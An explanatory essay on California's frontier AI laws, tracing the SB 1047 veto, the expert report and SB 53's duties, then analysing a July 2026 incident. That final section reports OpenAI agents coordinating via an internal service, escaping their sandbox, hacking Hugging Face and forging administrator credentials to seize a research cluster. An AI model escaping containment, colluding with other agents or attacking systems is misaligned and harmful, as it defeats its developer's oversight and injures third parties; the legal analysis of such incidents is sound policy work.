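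Newsom rejected the argument that regulation should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. If OpenAI influenced him, it was more likely through its warning about the economy. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public.

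Investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, also opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) put the industry's opposition in its headline. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, went further, saying the veto demonstrated the "enduring power and influence" of a wealthy industry. She may have been right, but she inferred the industry's influence from the veto itself. The bill's supporters also included influential people, among them Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several Hollywood celebrities.

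Concern about open models is the best supported of the reasons missing from the veto message, because Newsom raised it himself. At a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September, he said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. He didn't explain how the bill would cause it, but the most likely answer is that developers could be liable for copies of their models that other people modify. That is also an inference, and it is odd that the message omits a concern he had voiced twelve days earlier.

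Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. He said that Newsom's criticisms conflicted, since they implied that the bill went both too far and not far enough. This is a little unfair, because a law can cover too few models and still burden those it covers too heavily. He had a stronger complaint about timing, saying that he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office while there was still time to amend the bill.

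Wiener also said that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That overlooks ordinary negligence law. The bill's supporters had said all summer that the bill merely restated that law. His point that voluntary commitments are not enforceable was stronger. He ended by saying he looked forward to working with the experts whom Newsom had asked for advice.

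### The working group and its idea of evidence

Newsom chose three people to lead the group. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had publicly opposed SB 1047. Jennifer Tour Chayes was a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. As a California Supreme Court justice, he had written the court's 2019 decision limiting a gas company's duty of care after a leak. The report's lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie.

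The group circulated a draft in March 2025. Its reviewers included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many claims about catastrophic AI risk, and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who specializes in torts. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on 17 June. It set out eight principles for legislators and took no position on any particular bill.

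Bommasani and colleagues adopted Newsom's demand for evidence but defined evidence more broadly than he had. Decisions in medicine can often wait for randomized trials, but AI has no comparably rigorous science of testing. They therefore argued that legislators should also use forecasts, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They wrote that evidence is not limited to "observed harms". On this point they were closer to Wiener than to Newsom, whose veto message showed a preference for known risks.

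Developers had also produced new evidence since the veto. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest safeguards to date because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The first draft of SB 1047 had used almost the same test to decide which models were exempt. Critics had called that test impossible to meet, and Anthropic was now saying that its own model did not meet it. The draft would also have allowed Anthropic to release the model with extra protection if no unreasonable risk remained.

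Bommasani and colleagues recommended laws that would generate evidence where it is missing, which is the main reason they put disclosure first. A legislator who doesn't know how companies test their models can't sensibly require a particular test, but can require companies to describe the tests they run. Legislators can then use those descriptions as evidence when they write the next law.

### Trust but verify

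The group summarized its approach as "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan often quoted when discussing arms control. Applied to AI, it means drawing on companies' knowledge of their own systems without taking their safety claims on faith.

Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had no settled norms about what to publish and were systematically opaque in several areas, including how they acquired training data, what safety and security practices they followed, how they tested models before release and what effects the models had afterwards. Publishing this information would let customers compare products and show the public which companies were lagging. The group thought legislators should set clear standards for disclosure, since each company would otherwise choose the facts that flattered it.

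A published claim may still be wrong, so outsiders need to be able to check it. SB 1047 would have relied on auditors whom the developers hired and paid. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a safe harbour, or legal protection, for third parties who test a model in good faith. Without one, a researcher who gets a model to produce dangerous instructions may have broken the company's terms of use, and the company could close her account or threaten to sue. An independent tester with this protection has less reason than a paid auditor to go easy on the company, but she can usually examine only the public version of the model.

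The group recommended clear whistleblower protections because employees can see things that outside testers can't, such as a warning that managers ignored. In the invented Northgate case, outsiders might have found the weakness in the released model, but only someone inside the company could have revealed that the chief executive knew about it.

The fourth instrument was a system for reporting adverse events, which are harms or near misses that happen once people are using a model. The group wrote that even a perfect safety policy cannot prevent every serious failure. In aviation, pilots have reported close calls for decades, and investigators use the reports to prevent crashes. Bommasani and colleagues thought existing regulators could handle many of the problems reported this way, so the state might not need a new AI agency. Reports of minor misuse may reveal a pattern, but they are less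 useful against a danger that gives no warning, such as an engineered virus, because the first successful attack would already be a catastrophe.

All of these rules need a threshold to determine whom they cover, and the group gave a qualified answer to Newsom's first objection. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised legislators to decide what a rule should achieve before choosing a measure. For example, the number of users suits a rule about widespread effects better than computing power does, but nobody knows that number until the model is in use. The group also wanted legislators to be able to change the measure as AI develops, not just the figure. SB 1047 had no way to switch to a different measure.

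### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the internet

The group supported these recommendations with historical examples, including tobacco. In January 1954, American cigarette companies ran newspaper advertisements saying they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to fund research. Over the following decades, their own scientists and lawyers acknowledged in private that smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive, while the companies kept disputing this in public. From cases like this, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should use an industry's expertise but need robust ways to verify its safety claims independently.

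Energy companies provide a similar example, except that much of the hidden knowledge consisted of forecasts. Exxon's scientists began modelling the warming effect of carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. When Geoffrey Supran and colleagues checked the company's projections in 2023, they found that most had been accurate, although Exxon had publicly cast doubt on climate models for years. The lesson for AI is that a simulation can be good evidence long before the harm occurs, and that the company best placed to run it may have reasons not to share the result. The comparison is limited because Exxon's models rested on well-understood physics, whereas no one has a comparably reliable model of how often a chatbot's advice will lead to a successful attack.

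The group took a different lesson from the internet, which its designers built for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another. Engineers have been adding security ever since, which is very expensive because so much already depends on the original design. Bommasani and colleagues used such cases to argue that early choices are hard to reverse and that developers should assess risks before making them. SB 1047's duties had begun before training for a similar reason.

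Tobacco is an awkward precedent for a policy that relies on disclosure. The warnings Congress required on cigarette packets from 1966 did not reveal what the companies knew. Whistleblowers and lawsuits revealed it by making millions of internal documents public in the 1990s. The federal labelling law also helped the companies in court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that it blocked some claims that cigarette makers should have warned smokers more clearly. This history supports the group's case for whistleblower protection and independent checks, but it suggests that legislators who create a disclosure duty should say whether injured people can still sue.

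### Liability and duties of care

None of the group's eight principles recommends a liability rule or a duty of care. In their survey of other states' laws, Bommasani and colleagues mention that Colorado had imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers of AI systems. That law concerned discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic risk, and they cited it as an example of state activity without recommending that California copy it.

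Most of what they did recommend had a counterpart in the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | The group's eight principles |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Redacted safety protocols and audit reports | Required disclosure, to clear standards |
| Outside checks | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires | Third-party evaluation, with safe harbours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
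| Incidents | Reports to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Adverse event reporting |
| Coverage | Computing power and training cost | Thresholds that fit the purpose and can change |
| Care duty | Yes | No recommendation |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No recommendation |

The group's principles leave room for stricter rules once there is evidence to support them, and it was not judging SB 1047, so the last two rows should not be read as a rejection. But a legislator looking for a bill that Newsom might sign could find support for the first five rows in a report Newsom had commissioned, and none for the last two. Wiener drew on the report when he wrote SB 53.

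Disclosure could also make a care duty easier to apply. If every leading company published its tests and safeguards, a judge could see which precautions were common and which company had skipped them. Courts could make the same comparison in an ordinary negligence case, without a new statute. But disclosure would not help if all the companies published weak plans, as Amodei had warned Newsom they might.

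## SB 53: what the 2025 law requires and what it leaves out

In January 2025, just over three months after the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53. It kept two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: protection for AI workers who reported catastrophic risks, and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it as a slimmed-down version of the vetoed bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, one Senate committee passed it 13–0. The full Senate passed it 37–0. Wiener added the rules on safety plans and incidents between July and September, while the bill was in the Assembly.

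### The July expansion and the audit requirement

On 9 July, three weeks after Newsom's expert group published the California Report, Wiener announced that he was turning SB 53 into a transparency law. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new duties as safety commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily. The US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

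The July text required developers that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to publish a "safety and security protocol", SB 1047's term for its safety plans. SB 1047's protocol had to satisfy a duty of care, but the new one only had to describe "in specific detail" what the developer did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers would define their own protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them."

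The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill tougher on 16 July 2025. *SB 53* (2025), which the committee wrote for that day's hearing, sets out the amendments. Every large developer would have needed a yearly audit by an independent firm from 2030, because the committee thought companies should not assess themselves, just as students should not grade their own exams. The late start would have given the small auditing industry time to grow.

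The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its protocol. The auditor would also have listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance, so a developer could not have avoided criticism by writing a vague protocol.

The same amendments limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a threshold Anthropic had recently suggested. They also set tiered penalties, from at most $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to as much as $10 million for a repeated, knowing and dangerous one. Companies would have had 30 days to correct a first violation of the lesser kind.

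### The September rewrite

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward. The committee released SB 53 with amendments on 29 August, and a much longer rewrite followed on 5 September. The bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that the August amendments removed the audits. For its September hearing, Bauer-Kahan's committee wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which lists the cuts and attributes them to "opposition concerns".

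Wiener's staff would not say who had proposed individual edits to the bill, and Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The spokesman also said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group.

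In a July letter reprinted by a legislative committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected to requiring developers to describe their safeguards in "specific detail". They argued that a developer might have to keep using an outdated method and that the details could help attackers, and compared the requirement to making a bank post the locations of its security cameras online. The final text requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The groups also wanted existing model cards (documents that developers publish about new models) to count as transparency reports, and they opposed letting the Attorney General redefine who was covered. The Legislature agreed with them on both points.

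The trade groups did not get two of the changes they wanted, which were to make the law depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size and to allow at least 60 days to correct any violation. The final text has no correction period, not even the 30 days in the July version, and it replaces the earlier penalty tiers with a single maximum of $1 million. A serious repeat offender therefore faces a tenth of the earlier maximum. An honest paperwork mistake could in theory cost a hundred times more than before, although the penalty has to reflect how severe the violation was.

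The final law narrowed whistleblower protections more than the trade groups had asked in their letter. They had objected to calling contractors "employees" but suggested a new term that would still have protected both. The September text dropped contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaked trade secrets and bad publicity, and that the sponsors had looked for a balance.

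One September change made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a plan, and the final text also required them to "comply with" it.

### Who supported the final bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it favored disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and argued that, without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In 2024 its chief executive had warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices. SB 53 partly addresses that worry by penalizing companies that break their plans, but it doesn't stop them from declaring weak ones.

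OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. It got a small part of this, since the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule is at least as strict. Google took no public position. CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* described Meta and OpenAI as "seemingly making peace" with the bill, but the San Francisco Public Press reported that only Anthropic supported it publicly and that Meta had launched a political committee to resist AI regulation.

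The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The Assembly passed it 57–7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

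### Who is covered, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A startup that fine-tunes another company's large model does not become a frontier developer unless it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

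The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that spends billions on training but sells little would have only the lighter duties. The trade groups pointed out that the California Report had advised against such company-level thresholds, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models. The Legislature kept the revenue threshold anyway, to spare smaller companies.

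Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things in the incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
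- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a risk has to involve both the large-scale harm and one of these three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the death toll and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

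The second category excludes some dangers that SB 1047 covered. If a criminal gang used a model to plan each step of an attack on a power grid, and a person checked every command, the attack would fall outside this category because a human supervised it, even if it cost $5 billion. The July text had included models that "assist in a cyberattack". SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure whether a model carried them out or materially helped someone else do so.

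The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, falls in share prices, and information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. That last condition fixes a problem that an Assembly committee had noticed in SB 1047, under which the "public" source could itself have been another advanced AI system.

### The duties, step by step

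A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before a release, whether outsiders test its models, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also address the use of models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

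Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies' reports need to include little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July text had also required large developers to explain why they decided to release the model and what the limits of their tests were, but the final law dropped both requirements.

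Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, whereas the July text of the bill would have made the assessments public.

Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident, which the law defines as one of several serious events, has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but developers can amend their reports later, which addresses most of that objection.

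SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they left out and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand an unredacted copy of a safety plan. SB 53 does not give him that right, although he can use his general power to subpoena records when investigating a violation.

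The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. The Attorney General might still sue under the state's unfair competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and allows injunctions.

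### Whistleblowers

California already had a general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law protects employees in every industry who report a violation of law, but doesn't protect contractors or employees who report a danger that involves no violation.

SB 53 fills part of the second gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.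 Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

At Northgate, the invented developer from the SB 1047 example, the head of safety could report her fears about the model, but an engineer in the sales department who read her memo could report only a violation of law. This section would not protect the outside biologists who found the weakness. The Future of Privacy Forum wrongly describes the section as covering contractors.

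SB 53 protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a danger, so she can report it before anyone is hurt and is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. The San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it reported that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, unless they accurately predict a catastrophe. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require an injury, but the statute uses that term only to identify which employees it covers. Wiener correctly told the newspaper that the law protects reports made before or after harm.

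A better criticism, made in the Tech Policy Press article *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is that SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't provide compensatory or punitive damages. The article predicted lawsuits over what employees can recover if they win. The section mentions injunctions and legal fees, and preserves whatever remedies other state laws provide.

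### Publish a plan, then follow it

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, but it does not require developers to take reasonable care.

Northgate had promised eight weeks of outside testing but released its model after five. A second invented company, Eastmoor, has a similar model. Eastmoor's framework promises that two employees will spend two days asking the model about weapons, and the chief executive will then consider the results. The employees do this, the chief executive considers the results for ten minutes, and Eastmoor releases the model.

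Eastmoor has probably complied with SB 53, but Northgate has violated it, even though Northgate tested its model for more than 17 times as long as Eastmoor did. If Northgate also implied in its transparency report that it had finished the tests, it has committed a second violation.

Eastmoor's plan could not be empty. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that a document with no safeguards is not a framework. But the committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and a court would find it hard to read a minimum testing period into the word "approaches".

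Northgate saved $30 million by releasing early, and it would owe at most $1 million for skipping the tests and another $1 million for the misleading report. The Attorney General could seek these penalties at once without showing that anyone had been hurt, whereas SB 1047's penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat. But SB 53's penalties apply to broken promises and bad reporting, and they are small for companies of this size.

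Developers have an incentive to promise less. A lawyer advising Northgate would tell it to replace "eight weeks" with "an appropriate period", because nobody could prove it had broken a promise that vague. The audit clause in the July text would have discouraged this.

The effect shouldn't be exaggerated. Suppose Northgate sees a 20 percent chance that it will want to break a certain promise. Making the promise then exposes it to an expected penalty of at most

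0.2 × $1 million = $200,000

A penalty that small would not lead a company with more than $500 million in revenue to weaken its safety plan, but it also gives the company little reason to keep an expensive promise. Reputation probably matters more for both decisions. Customers and employees can compare Eastmoor's two days with Northgate's eight weeks, and a company that shortens its tests must publish the change and justify it. This pressure works only if people read the frameworks and care about the differences.

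### Care language that survived

The last of the law's introductory findings states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This is the law's only statement that developers should be careful, and nobody can enforce it. A court can use a finding to interpret an unclear clause, but a finding doesn't impose a duty.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the words "foreseeable" and "material". Unlike in negligence law, "foreseeable" here only determines which risks the developer has to write about. The framework must describe how the developer handles any foreseeable and material danger, even if it does so badly. Chamber of Progress complained to the committee that the definition was vague and lacked objective thresholds, and the law does not say how probable a risk must be to count as material. But a developer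 that misjudges this risks a penalty for an incomplete document, which is a much smaller problem than SB 1047's duty of care would have posed.

A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The trade groups had wanted the law to punish only intentional falsehoods, or at least only intentional or reckless ones. Under the final text, a developer that believed its false statement can still break the law if it had no reasonable basis for it.

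This is close to a duty of care, but it covers developers' statements rather than their models. If Eastmoor announced that its model posed no material biological risk, the Attorney General could ask whether two days of questioning the model made that statement reasonable. Eastmoor could avoid the problem by writing only that two employees had questioned the model for two days and noticed nothing alarming. The clause encourages companies to test more or claim less, and claiming less is cheaper.

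### The framework as evidence of negligence

SB 53 leaves ordinary negligence law in place. Its duties add to those under other laws, and it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". If someone used Eastmoor's model to make a weapon, the victims could still sue Eastmoor for negligence and could show the jury its framework.

A company's own rules are normally admissible in such a case. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a police driver, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. They aren't conclusive, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Northgate's broken promise would be evidence against it, but it could argue that five weeks was still reasonable.

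The victims might try a stronger argument based on the words "comply with". Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury to people like the plaintiff. A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework. The victims would argue that Northgate's promise of eight weeks of testing became a legal requirement when the company published its framework, so breaking it would make the company presumptively negligent. Either side could win this argument. Northgate would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and that the state never decided how long tests should last. The victims would answer that the law's findings name biological attacks as one of the dangers that prompted it.

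Eastmoor could not use the presumption in reverse, because obeying a statute is not a complete defence to negligence. The victims could compare its framework with those of its competitors. If everyone else tested for weeks, Eastmoor's two days of testing would look careless even though they complied with SB 53. Without the published frameworks, the victims might need years of litigation to learn what each company did.

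Another 2025 law, AB 316, helps plaintiffs. Since January 2026, it has barred businesses that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. A developer can still deny that its carelessness caused the injury, or argue that it had no duty to protect people from a stranger's crime. SB 1047 would have weakened the second argument. Under SB 53, the victims could cite the finding about "due care" and hope that a judge gives it some weight.

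The California Report had suggested, in a passage the committee quoted, that disclosure might *reduce* companies' exposure to lawsuits. But the passage assumed that third parties would verify the disclosures. A clean audit would have helped a developer before a jury, whereas under SB 53 the developer has only its own account to offer.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 |
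|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to avoid creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework, follow it and don't mislead |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Duties before training | Safety plan, cybersecurity, shutdown capability | None specific to training |
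| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Harm or imminent threat needed for a penalty | Yes | No |
| Injunctions over safety duties | For any violation | Not mentioned |

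### Were safety and liability traded away?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments had removed powerful liability and transparency provisions. It calculated that the $1 million maximum penalty for a disaster with 50 victims came to $20,000 a life. That calculation is mistaken because the penalty is for failing to publish, report or follow a plan. Causing a disaster is not itself a violation of SB 53, and the law does not limit what victims could recover in a negligence suit. SB 53 omits SB 1047's statutory duty of care and the Attorney General's express power to seek damages for breaching it, but it does not reduce developers' existing liability.

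The criticism is stronger on safety. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, from Stanford Law School, concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", with no ban on deployment and no required audit. This is slightly too harsh, because large developers must also report results and carry out the plans they disclose. But the analysis is right that a developer can comply with the whole law without making a dangerous model any safer.

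Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of the bill, defended it to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy". He argued, as the California Report did, that the state should first collect information to help it target later rules. This is a good reason to postpone a duty of care, since a judge in 2025 would have had few published practices to compare a developer's with.

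The need to gather evidence before setting standards is a poor reason for most of the cuts the Legislature made to SB 53 in August and September. The July text included several of the best ways to gather that evidence: audits, published assessments of internal use, companies' reasons for releasing their models, and warnings from contractors. None of these would have told a developer how safe its model had to be. Some of the cuts had other justifications, such as protecting trade secrets, and the audits would not have started until 2030.

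The law also has no procedure for turning evidence into standards. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department does not have to consider the quality of the published frameworks or whether the state should require particular safeguards. In November 2025, six weeks after Newsom signed the law, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he had no plans to update it.

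## SB 53 in its first year: the incident that fell below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports California's position that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in favor of a narrower law.

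### How the agents got out

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit how an agent can affect the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains how the agents got past those limits.

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and later found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt it, but the leaders in charge did not realize that the agents had been working together, and the company resumed its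 cybersecurity tests.

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Their test had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Some agents looked for help on other companies' systems, and on 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face. Most already had the right answers but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. It did not, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. Other agents read the messages, recognized the activity as hacking and refused to join in.

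Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and the software it distributes was clean. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says it detected them through a security alert on 19 July, connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and announced this on 21 July. But the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, alleges that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of its loss of control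 only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters because reporting deadlines normally run from the day a developer discovers an incident.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described another escape the day before, in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organizations by the end of September.

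### Applying SB 53's definition

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. The table compares each kind with the July facts, assuming that the main model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. That assumption is fairly safe because OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models.

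| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changing or copying them, that "results in death or bodily injury" | OpenAI described no theft of weights, and nobody reported an injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The right kind of conduct, but nowhere near the required scale |
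| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", under further conditions | Arguable |

The incident falls short of the second row only because the harm was too small. A catastrophic risk must involve one of three kinds of conduct, and the agents arguably engaged in two of them by carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The incident falls short of the third row only because nobody was hurt. A model can escape, break into another company and take control of part of its developer's network without triggering that clause. The California Report had recommended collecting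 reports of near misses as well as harms, but SB 53 leaves out most near misses.

Only the last kind of incident requires no injury. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Whether these facts meet either condition is open to argument.

The agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but subverting controls does not necessarily involve deception. The best evidence of deception is that the agents forged administrator credentials, which made OpenAI's systems treat them as administrators. No court has decided whether that is deception "against the frontier developer" or only against its software. The agents could hardly have deceived OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning, since those weren't running during these tests.

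The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would hack OpenAI. The earlier escapes happened in training and weren't part of an evaluation.

*Increased risk.* OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. If "demonstrates" means showing that the danger is greater than people thought, the incident demonstrated increased risk. A narrower reading would require the deception itself to have made a catastrophe more likely, which is harder to show because the agents were trying to get answers to a test.

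The state's position is therefore defensible, and for three of the four kinds of incident it is plainly right. For the fourth, a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to file a report anyway. If the reporting period began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had made the incident public.

### Applying SB 1047's definition

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The enrolled text defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by one of four means. Two of them don't fit the July facts, because OpenAI described no escape or theft of weights and no outsider was using the model without permission. The other two fit well:

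- The model was "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI's testers had asked for solutions to set tasks and had not asked for an attack on another company.
- There was a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". The sandbox failed to keep the agents off the internet, and OpenAI's process for escalating warnings failed as well.

Neither depends on injury or deception, so most of the argument would have been about risk. The bill required an increase in the risk of critical harm, such as $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. It set no minimum for the increase, so a rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million would have counted if someone could demonstrate it. During the incident, uncontrolled agents had powerful access to Hugging Face, whose files developers around the world download and run. That probably raised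 the chance of serious damage for a few days, even though the company later found no tampering.

OpenAI could have replied that the incident revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. SB 53's fourth category has the same ambiguity, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would have relied on it. But few companies would have wanted to explain to the Attorney General why such a warning sign didn't require a report. SB 1047 would probably have required one, so Wiener has the stronger argument on this point.

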